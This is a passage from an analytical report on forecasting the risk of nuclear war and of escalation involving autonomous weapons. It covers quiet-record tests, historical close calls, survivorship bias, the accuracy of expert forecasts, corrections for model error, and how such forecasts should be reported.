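The table assumes that the risk was the same every year. If it was instead 0.5% a year for seventy years and 5% a year for the last ten, the chance of a quiet record is 42%, compared with 1.7% if it was 5% throughout. The quiet of the first seventy years is therefore not evidence against a forecast that the risk has recently jumped to 5%.

To test a model fairly against the historical record, the analyst has to run it with past conditions. If it still gives a probability of 5% with the weapons, warning times and rivalries of 1975, the absence of catastrophic escalation in the record is evidence against it. If it gives 0.5% for 1975 and 5% for 2026, the record mainly tests the lower figure, and other evidence has to support the increase.

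Some conditions can change in ways that lower the risk while others change in ways that raise it. Toton and Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, note that the United States has better sensors, equipment and training than in 1962, but also that more states now have nuclear weapons. The historical record would overstate today's risk because of the first change and understate it because of the second.

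### When exposure to autonomous weapons began

The choice of starting date largely determines the result for autonomous weapons but barely affects it for nuclear war. If the annual probability of nuclear war were 5%, the chance of there having been none so far would be 1.7% counting from 1945 and 2.0% counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

| Possible start of exposure | Years to 2026 | Chance of a quiet record at 5% a year | At 1% a year |
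|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy introduces the Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically (1980) | 46 | 9% | 63% |
| Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in Iraq (2003) | 23 | 31% | 79% |
| Reported use of Kargu-2 attack drones in Libya (2020) | 6 | 74% | 94% |
| India and Pakistan exchange large numbers of drones (May 2025) | 1.4 | 93% | 99% |

Six quiet years are only 1.3 times as likely if the annual probability is 1% as if it is 5%. A constant 5% would fail the test only after 59 quiet years. Even at 22% a year, the highest figure calculated earlier for the Longterm Wiki's chain with a missing factor, there is a 23% chance of six quiet years. But a single quiet year is enough to reject an estimate as extreme as 99.6% a year, which is the result of multiplying the wiki's printed steps without any missing factor.

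The right starting date depends on the crisis chain. A Phalanx gun fires at objects flying towards its own ship, and a rival would seldom go to war over the loss of such an object. Counting the gun's 46 years as exposure for armed drones on patrol would therefore be misleading. The Libyan case is closer in technology. A UN panel of experts reported that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, although it did not establish that they had chosen their own targets. But Libya was in a civil war, so the case is weak evidence about rival states at peace.

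For a chain that starts with an unapproved attack between states at peace, exposure begins when both states operate such weapons within reach of each other. Many pairs of rivals may not have reached that point, so counting exposure in pair-years is clearer. Three pairs with two years each provide six pair-years. An analyst should choose the starting rule before calculating the result, because otherwise they could easily pick a date that makes a favoured estimate pass.

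Recent years also count for more than early ones if the number of weapons is growing. Suppose the number has doubled every year for six years and the danger is proportional to it. The six years then carry as much risk as just under two years at today's level (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + 1/32). If the risk at today's level is 5% a year, the chance of no catastrophic escalation over the six years would be 90%.

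### Close calls as evidence of luck or of safeguards

The eighty years without nuclear war included many incidents that some historians regard as near misses. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. It stresses that individuals averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Scouras (2021), in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory volume *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, argues that Cold War strategists prepared for a deliberate, massive attack, although accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use.

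Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviews incidents since the Second World War and argues that none came close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, makes an exception for the Cuban missile crisis but thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since. On this view, an alarm that officers investigated and dismissed is evidence that the safeguards worked.

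Toton and Scouras describe an incident on 23 August 1962, when the crew of an American B-52 carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons made a navigational error over Alaska. They flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course without noticing, and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace at a time when some Soviet fighters had a combat range of 400 miles. A ground radar station in Alaska then spotted the error and radioed a correction. The incident supports the case for luck, because the crew didn't notice their error, but also the case for safeguards, because the radar station did.

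The second incident took place on 26 October, during the missile crisis. Officers at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a scheduled test missile over the Pacific without Washington's knowledge, while the base was preparing other missiles to carry nuclear warheads. A Soviet observer near the base could have mistaken the test for an attack. No safeguard intervened. But nobody knows whether the Soviet Union noticed either the missile or the bomber, and Toton and Scouras acknowledge that nobody has assessed how likely either was to cause escalation.

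The lost bomber incident occurred two months before the missile crisis began, so it belongs in a model's rate for calm periods, although Toton and Scouras present it as part of the crisis. In October, the US Strategic Air Command raised its airborne alert from 12 flights a day to 66. If navigational errors were equally likely on every flight, they would have become five and a half times as frequent just when a mistake was most dangerous.

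Historians sometimes disagree about both what happened and how to interpret it. Scouras calls the disputed events aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 perhaps the most serious incident of all. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss. One example is Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. Some analysts believe that Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack and that the superpowers came close to war, while others think later accounts exaggerate the danger.

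The quiet-record test uses the absence of nuclear war to set an upper limit on how dangerous past incidents can have been on average. If the 60 incidents Baum and colleagues collected were independent and had an average 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would be less than a 5% chance that all 60 passed without one.

| Average chance per incident (q) | Chance that all 60 pass safely | Implied risk per year, over 70 years |
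|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | About 4% |
| 1% | 55% | About 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | About 0.09% |

Someone who attributes the absence of war in the 60 incidents to luck might put the risk at 1% per incident, while someone who credits safeguards might choose 0.1%. Their annual risks differ tenfold, yet a record without war is less than twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Some incidents may also have been far more dangerous than the average. If one of the 60 had an even chance of ending in war and the others 0.1% each, the chance of no war would still be 47%.

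Bennett suggests that a more complete list of close calls could help set a lower bound on nuclear risk, because some close calls presumably remain secret. Such a list would give a lower bound on the number of incidents, but a lower bound on the risk also requires a minimum value for q, which the two sides dispute.

Evidence about which barrier stopped each incident is more useful than the total number of incidents. Nearly all American missile display conferences ended at the first check, which is good evidence that this check works. One officer's refusal was the last barrier in only a handful of cases, and another officer might have acted differently. This matters for autonomous weapons because a drone will follow its rules even when they turn out to be dangerous.

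Two schools of thought disagree on how much added safeguards help in complex systems. The high-reliability school holds that training, a culture of safety and redundancy can make catastrophic errors extremely unlikely. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work founded the "normal accidents" school, argued that complex systems will always have unpredictable catastrophic failures and that a fix for one can introduce others. For example, a new rule that automatically recalls a drone fleet after a suspected error could leave a ship undefended or look to the other side like preparation for an attack. An analyst who adds a safeguard to a model should also consider which new failures it makes possible.

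How leaders interpret the record can affect the risk. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is dangerous. Leaders who credit their safeguards for every peaceful outcome may accept more dangerous crises later. Some have accepted great danger even without such confidence. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, observes that President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962 may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a leader would initiate a crisis while believing it.

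### Survivorship bias in records of catastrophe

Another objection to the quiet-record test is that only survivors can carry it out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this argument mainly for natural disasters that could have wiped out humanity, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. If one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so a count of past disasters may make them seem rarer than they are.

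Let P be the chance that a particular catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. There are three kinds of possible history. In a share 1 − P there is no catastrophe, in a share PQ there is one that people survive, and in the remaining P(1 − Q) nobody is left. People who exist today must be in one of the first two, so the chance that they find a catastrophe in their past is

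PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

Dividing the true probability P by this expression shows that the historical record understates the danger by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. Ćirković and colleagues consider a catastrophe with an even chance of happening (P = 0.5) and a 10% chance of human survival (Q = 0.1). Survivors would find it in their past only 9% of the time, so the record understates the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly cause extinction.

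Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this leaves out half the evidence. He accepts that the record tends to understate the true rate among worlds that have survived. But a world's long survival is also evidence that its rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

Suppose the annual probability of a war that would kill everyone is either 5% or 1%, and eighty years have passed without one. Someone who treats survival as a precondition for asking the question will say that the record is uninformative, because any observer would find a quiet record under either rate. Thomas would count survival as evidence for the lower rate, since it is 27 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. He imagines a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. The Martian could watch the quiet years and reasonably conclude that the danger was low, and Thomas argues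 that someone on Earth with the same information should conclude the same.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also argues against correcting risk estimates for the effect, though its author is "extremely uncertain". *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds that changing the assumptions about how observers are selected can completely change such effects, and argues that anyone who invokes or dismisses them should state those assumptions.

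Forecasters of war seldom need to settle this argument, because the correction is small whenever most people would survive. The factor (1 − P + PQ)/Q cannot exceed 1/Q, where Q can stand for the share of people who survive a war. If a war killed half of humanity, the record would understate the danger by less than a factor of two. For a war that killed 100,000 of the world's eight billion people, which historians would easily find in the record, the correction would be about one part in 80,000.

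Researchers who study older wars can usually ignore survivorship bias. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does not correct for it before 1960, because the probability of a conflict affecting all of mankind was negligible until then.

If survivorship bias does matter, the remedy is to use evidence that the catastrophe would not have erased. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* does this for cosmic disasters by using the formation times of planets. If disasters often sterilized planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. For war, the corresponding evidence comes from smaller clashes and the early steps of the crisis chain, which leave survivors to record them.

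### Revising a model that fails

When a model gives the quiet record a very small chance, the analyst can work through the following steps.

1. Write down which years, countries and weapons count as exposure, and keep to that choice.
2. Run the model with past conditions. If it has uncertain inputs, calculate the chance of the quiet record in each run and average the results.
3. Test the earlier steps of the chain in the same way, and find the first one where the expected number of events clearly exceeds the known number.
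4. Look for an independent explanation, such as secrecy, a definition of "incident" that is too broad, or an escalation probability taken from a more dangerous kind of crisis. Change only what that evidence supports.
5. Repeat the test on a period or a pair of countries that played no part in the revision.

The third step is worth doing even when the final figure passes. For example, a model might assume three unapproved drone attacks a year between rival states at peace, a 40% chance that each attack leads to retaliation, and a 20% chance that retaliation grows into catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.24 a year, and the chance of six years without one is 24%, so the final figure passes. But the model also predicts 18 attacks and about seven retaliations over those six years, and there is no confirmed case of either.

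Secrecy could explain why no attacks are known. If the public hears of only one in ten, the expected number of known attacks is 1.8, and the chance of hearing of none is 17%. Retaliation is harder to hide. If half of the retaliations became public, the chance of hearing of none would be under 3%. The analyst should therefore lower the attack rate or the chance of retaliation, whichever has weaker evidence. With one attack every two years and a 20% chance of retaliation, the expected number of retaliations in six years falls to 0.6, which fits the record. The annual risk of catastrophe falls from 21% to 2%, with the last step of the estimate unchanged.

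A revised model that passes may still be wrong, because a record without a catastrophe is consistent with many rates. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never occurred. It recommended working on smaller, testable pieces of the problem. Toton and Scouras agree, and propose first testing any model of nuclear deterrence on the known close calls of the Cuban missile crisis. They also warn that more technical detail does not necessarily make a model's predictions more certain. For autonomous weapons, a modeller could start with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, using only what the crews' commanders knew beforehand, and check whether the model gives such mistakes a high probability.

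## Judging and reporting a decade-long forecast

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophic escalation by 2036 has to wait ten years for a single result. If no such escalation occurs, that result does little to show whether 20% was a better forecast than 2%, because the first gave it an 80% chance and the second 98%. Researchers have therefore tested long-range judgement on other questions, which provide more outcomes.

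### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues avoided that wait in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024) by scoring forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

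The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On nuclear proliferation, experts averaged 0.034 and other well-informed people 0.057. When experts gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. Errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as errors on proliferation.

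Some long-range skill therefore exists, but escalation is probably closer to the border questions. A weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists can follow, whereas borders often change because of wars that few people expected. The evidence is also thin, since there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The answer scale was too coarse to test a claim of 1–5% a year, because answers had to be multiples of 10% and a forecaster who thought the chance was 4% had to enter zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

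In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with the probabilities their ten-year figures would imply if the annual rate were constant.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Experts' ten-year figure, compounded | Other forecasters | Others' ten-year figure, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
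| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages stay close to a constant rate of about 0.5% a year. The other forecasters' averages rise much more slowly than their first answer implies. These forecasters may have underestimated how risk accumulates or expected the danger to fall. Uncertainty about a constant rate would also slow the rise.

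The experts scored better on nuclear war over the first 25 years because there was none. But their forecast of 11% implied an 89% chance of no war, and the other forecasters' 18% implied 82%, so the outcome barely favours the experts. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalises misplaced confidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If a war happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

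### What experts and superforecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

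The institute later scored the questions that had come due by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and their accuracy was not clearly related to their estimates of long-term risk. We therefore can't use a good record on short-term questions alone to decide whose nuclear forecast to trust. Forecasts about autonomous weapons also depend on the speed of AI progress, which both groups underestimated. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

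In the institute's largest survey on nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would "cause the death of more than 10 million humans" within a five-year period. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, a wider spread than the gap between the expert and superforecaster medians.

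| Survey and group | Event | End of period | Median | Per year, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005, security experts | Nuclear attack | 2015 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament, 2022, nuclear experts | A tenth of humanity killed | 2030 | 1% | 0.11% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed | 2030 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, experts | Over 10 million killed | 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
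| Williams and colleagues, 2024, superforecasters | Over 10 million killed | 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The later forecasts concern events far more severe than a single attack, so their lower annual figures do not show that experts became less worried after 2005. The superforecasters' figures are harder to explain, because their annual rates are nearly equal for very different death tolls. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, eighty times the threshold in the 2024 survey. Different people answered the two surveys, but the similarity suggests they paid more attention to the words "nuclear catastrophe" than to the number of deaths.

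None of these surveys included a question about autonomous weapons. The closest question in the 2024 survey concerns an inadvertent nuclear detonation, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The median expert gave this a 1.3% chance before 2030 and said it would triple their forecast of catastrophe, from 5% to 15%. Scenarios with such a detonation therefore account for about 0.2 of the 5 percentage points (0.013 × 15). A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, with a 25% chance and a multiplier of 2.3, accounts for nearly 3 points. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, but they suggest that experts worry more about wars started deliberately than about mistakes.

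Williams and colleagues also looked for ways to judge the forecasters before 2045. They included questions that resolve in 2026 and asked each participant to predict the median expert's answers. People who predict their colleagues well may understand the subject better, but they may just know what their profession believes. This test can't detect an error that the whole profession shares.

### A dispute between skilled forecasters

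In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a forecasting group called Samotsvety estimated the risk that someone living in London would die in a nuclear strike. Its members put the chance of a fatal nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next month at 0.067%. They gave an 18% chance that such an exchange would include a strike on London, a 25% chance that a well-informed resident would fail to leave in time, and a 78% chance that someone still there would die. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 24 expected deaths per million people.

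J. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy, thought the group too confident that governments would contain a nuclear exchange. In a reply signed Peter and Josh, he and a colleague accept that an open question does not always deserve a 50–50 answer, but they object that any other starting point depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. A forecaster who treats containment and large-scale war as equally likely gives large-scale war a 50% chance. On the same facts, that chance falls to 17% if the forecaster splits containment into five outcomes (a single accident, one battlefield, one region, the whole of Ukraine, and Ukraine with its neighbours) and treats all six as equally likely. They also ask whether anyone has validated such methods on rare events.

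Track records could not show which forecasts were more accurate. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, few of which concerned events this rare. The month after Samotsvety's estimate was quiet, an outcome that had a 99.93% chance under that estimate and would have had a 99.3% chance if the danger had been ten times as high. The same difficulty affects estimates for the last steps of any crisis chain, on which experts at the Carnegie workshops differed by many orders of magnitude.

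Forecasts from different teams can also contradict each other when an analyst joins them into one chain. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), a team recruited by the forecasting platform gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. Samotsvety's monthly figure, held constant, would have meant a 0.8% chance of a fatal exchange in a year. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that 44% of exchanges become full-scale wars. That is far above Samotsvety's 18% for a strike on London, which a full-scale war would very probably include. Neither team made an error, because they were answering different questions about different periods, but combining a step from each in one chain would be a mistake.

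### Allowing for a wrong model

A model may be unsound however carefully the analyst chooses its inputs. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg address this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which examines arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth. If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw matters more than the calculated risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

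P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model of drone clashes gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and the analyst is 80% sure that the model is sound. If it is unsound, the analyst would estimate 5% instead. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%, nearly six times the model's figure. Better data that halved the model's figure would lower the overall probability only to 1.08%. An outside review that raised confidence in the model from 80% to 95% would matter far more, lowering the overall probability to 0.44%.

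The hardest number to choose is the probability of catastrophe if the model is unsound. An analyst who finds a flaw in the model falls back on the estimate they would have made without it, perhaps a survey median or a simple count of past crises. Correcting for model error can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it. For example, the printed steps of the Longterm Wiki's chain imply a 99.6% chance of catastrophe every year. The absence of any such catastrophe so far all but rules that out, so almost all the weight belongs on the estimate made without the chain.

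Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation, any of which can be wrong. In a crisis chain, the theory might be that wars begin through misunderstanding, the model is the list of steps, and the calculation is the multiplication. The wiki's chain has a faulty calculation if somebody scaled down the results, or a faulty model if somebody left out a step. Even if a chain's arithmetic is correct, its theory could still be wrong if leaders mostly start wars on purpose.

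Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk show how large such errors can be. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. For main engine failure alone, the managers also gave one in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center gave one in 300. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for mature rockets below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

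NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The Challenger accident was also a common-cause failure. A joint in the booster rocket had a rubber seal and a backup seal, and cold weather on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

An outsider could have used the formula before the accident. Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure of 0.001%, and would otherwise have guessed 2%, should have put the risk at 0.99 × 0.001% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.021%, or about one in 4,800. A 1% doubt about the managers' reasoning would therefore have made the estimate about 21 times their figure.

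Using what engineers had learned over thirty years, NASA later estimated that the risk of losing the shuttle was about one in 12 on the first flight and one in 90 on the last ones. Even if the risk had been one in 12 on every flight, there was a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss, so the early successes were weak evidence of safety. Most of the improvement came after the two accidents showed engineers what to fix, rather than steadily with experience. Forecasters who assume that armed forces will steadily make their drones safer over ten years should explain how those forces would learn without a disaster.

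### Whether to publish the number

Numbers convey probabilities more precisely than words do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. Williams and colleagues cite a later survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

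Hellman argues that governments need an absolute figure for the risk of nuclear war, even a crude one, because they cannot otherwise judge whether the risk is acceptable. He also asks whether a country can responsibly stake its existence on a strategy whose chance of failure is totally unknown. A change to nuclear policy that would be dangerous if the annual probability of war were 0.0001% might be highly desirable if it were 1%. A crude estimate can be enough to act on. For example, a government that would accept at most 0.0001% a year knows that it has to act if the lowest credible estimate is 0.001%.

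He arrives at his own range, roughly 0.3–3% a year, by discarding values that seem clearly too high or too low. The decades without nuclear war support the upper limit. The lower limit rests on his feeling that a thousand years is too long for deterrence to last. Most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed, but they had no more evidence than he did.

Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, questions the validity of such estimates, which vary widely and come from intuition or simple analysis. Answers in the Lugar survey ranged from 0% to 100%, and only 18 of the 79 experts chose the most common range, 1–9%. Scouras also notes that personal estimates tend to cluster at 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition produces only a few distinct values. Some estimates look less plausible in hindsight. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a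 nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion in the nineteen years since would be about 1.4%.

Hellman and Scouras disagree less than these passages suggest. Hellman wants decisions to be "risk-informed, not risk-based", a phrase from the risk analyst George Apostolakis, so that a calculated figure is one consideration among several. Scouras thinks the work is worth doing even if it never produces a precise answer, because governments already act on unstated guesses about the risk. Hellman's proposal for a serious study led Congress to commission one from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and Scouras sat on the committee. Its 2023 report stresses that policymakers need to understand each method's assumptions and limits before relying on its results.

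Hellman and Scouras differ on whether to multiply probability by harm. Hellman does so when he compares nuclear terrorism with nuclear war, and concludes that war is the greater risk unless it is at least 10,000 times less likely. Scouras objects that the product hides differences that matter for policy. A 1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths and a 0.0001% annual chance of a billion deaths both average 1,000 deaths a year, but a government would prepare for them very differently. A report on autonomous weapons should therefore give the probability and the number of deaths separately.

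Publishing a forecast is easiest to justify when readers can see how the analyst reached the number. A bare "1–5%" can come to seem authoritative as people repeat it, even though they can't tell whether it came from records, a survey or a guess. If the analyst also publishes the inputs, other people can find mistakes, as they could with the wiki's estimate.

### When comparisons between safeguards hold

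Many decisions only require a ranking of safeguards, which can be reliable even when the estimate of absolute risk is not. A safeguard that cuts the risk by 25% is better than one that cuts it by 10%, whether the initial risk is 0.01% or 10%, because both cuts apply to the same initial risk. Williams and colleagues, for example, asked survey participants how far various policies would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. One policy was a joint framework for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses.

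| Policy | Relative cut, experts | Relative cut, superforecasters | Absolute cut, experts | Absolute cut, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 0.85 points | 0.1 points |
| Reviews of safeguards against accidental use | 20% | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 0.5 points | 0.04 points |
| All six general policies together | 50% | 42% | 2 points | 0.3 points |

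The two groups' median relative cuts differ by at most a factor of three, while their absolute cuts differ by factors of about five to twelve. Both groups rank the communications network first, so a government could choose it over the other policies without deciding which group is right about the overall danger. Their agreement doesn't prove that the network would work.

The history of nuclear power supports the same approach. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers found in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after operators made a small loss of coolant worse. The study had rated small leaks as more likely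 than large ones and had stressed the role of human error, so its comparisons between causes proved more useful than its claims about precision.

A ranking of safeguards can fail if they act on different routes to catastrophe. Suppose a recall system for drones halves the risk from accidental attacks but doesn't affect the risk from deliberate wars, while a hotline cuts both risks by 20%. The recall system is better only if accidents account for more than 40% of the total risk. The analyst needs to know how the risk divides between the two routes, but not the total.

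The absolute level of risk can also matter when a measure has side effects. If the hotline cuts the existing annual risk by 20% but adds 0.01 percentage points a year because an enemy could use it to send false messages, it helps when the existing risk is 1% and does harm when that risk is 0.01%. The level also matters when a measure costs money, since halving a risk of 1% a year may justify an expense that halving a risk of 0.0001% does not. Sometimes nobody knows whether a measure helps. Scouras notes that cutting nuclear arsenals would make the worst war less destructive but might make war more likely. For drones, a ban on returning fire without approval could prevent accidental battles but could also tempt an opponent to strike first.

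A safeguard's relative effect also shrinks when the estimated annual risk is close to certainty. In the wiki's printed chain, halving the 19.5% risk per incident lowers the annual probability only from 99.6% to 92%. If the annual probability were 4.2%, the same change would nearly halve it. An analyst who compares safeguards in a model with a badly inflated risk may wrongly conclude that none of them is worth having.

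### A reporting template

A reader can check a forecast only if it is detailed enough to show what would count as a success or a failure. The table lists the details needed and applies them to the wiki's claim of 1–5% a year, using the scenario with 25 incidents a year.

| Item | What to report | The 1–5% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Number of deaths or type of weapon used, and the part autonomous weapons play | The chain stops at a spiral of strikes and needs a step to a stated death toll, such as 100,000 within a year |
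| Period | First and last year | For example 2027–2036, with a separate figure for 2027 |
| Conditions | Countries, number of weapons, rules for opening fire, political climate | 25 incidents a year, a rate with no support in the record of unapproved attacks between states at peace |
| Range | What the two ends mean, and whether the central figure is a mean or a median | 0.5–22% a year if between 0.1% and 5% of spirals become catastrophes; these are trial values, not a 90% interval |
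| Main assumptions | The ones that move the result most, and the chance that the model is unsound | An unstated factor of about 0.9%, independent incidents and a constant rate for ten years |
| Significant digits | No more than the range supports | "4.2%" is too precise; even the first digit is uncertain |
| What would change the estimate | Observable events, and how far each would move the figure | A lower count of incidents, or evidence on how often spirals cause mass deaths |

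A forecast's period needs particular care, because people lose track of it when they repeat the forecast. In their own account of a 2015 survey, Williams and colleagues give the median as 5% over 25 years in the text but as 6.8% by 2030 in a table. These correspond to about 0.2% and 0.45% a year.

Rounding should depend on the size of the uncertainty. Williams and colleagues cite research by Jeffrey Friedman and others in which precise forecasts became less accurate after the researchers rounded them into coarse ranges. But that research used a forecasting tournament with many questions to score. One significant digit is enough for a probability that could be 0.5% or 20%. Very small values still need decimals, since rounding both 0.4% and 0.004% to "under 1%" hides a hundredfold difference. The analyst should keep all the digits during the calculation and round only at the end.

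In the last item of the template, the forecaster commits to revising the estimate if specified evidence appears. In the wiki's model, an analyst who found one incident a year instead of 25 would have to lower the estimate from 4.2% to about 0.17%. Evidence that one spiral in twenty kills at least 100,000 people would instead raise it from 4.2% to 22%. Writing down such figures in advance makes it harder for the forecaster to explain away whatever happens later.

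With these details, the claim would be roughly that 25 incidents a year from 2027 to 2036 give an annual probability of about 0.5–20% and a ten-year probability of about 5–90%. This assumes that the wiki's four steps hold at their midpoints and that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 spirals kill at least 100,000 people. With one incident a year and the same assumptions, the probabilities are about 0.02–1% and 0.2–9%.
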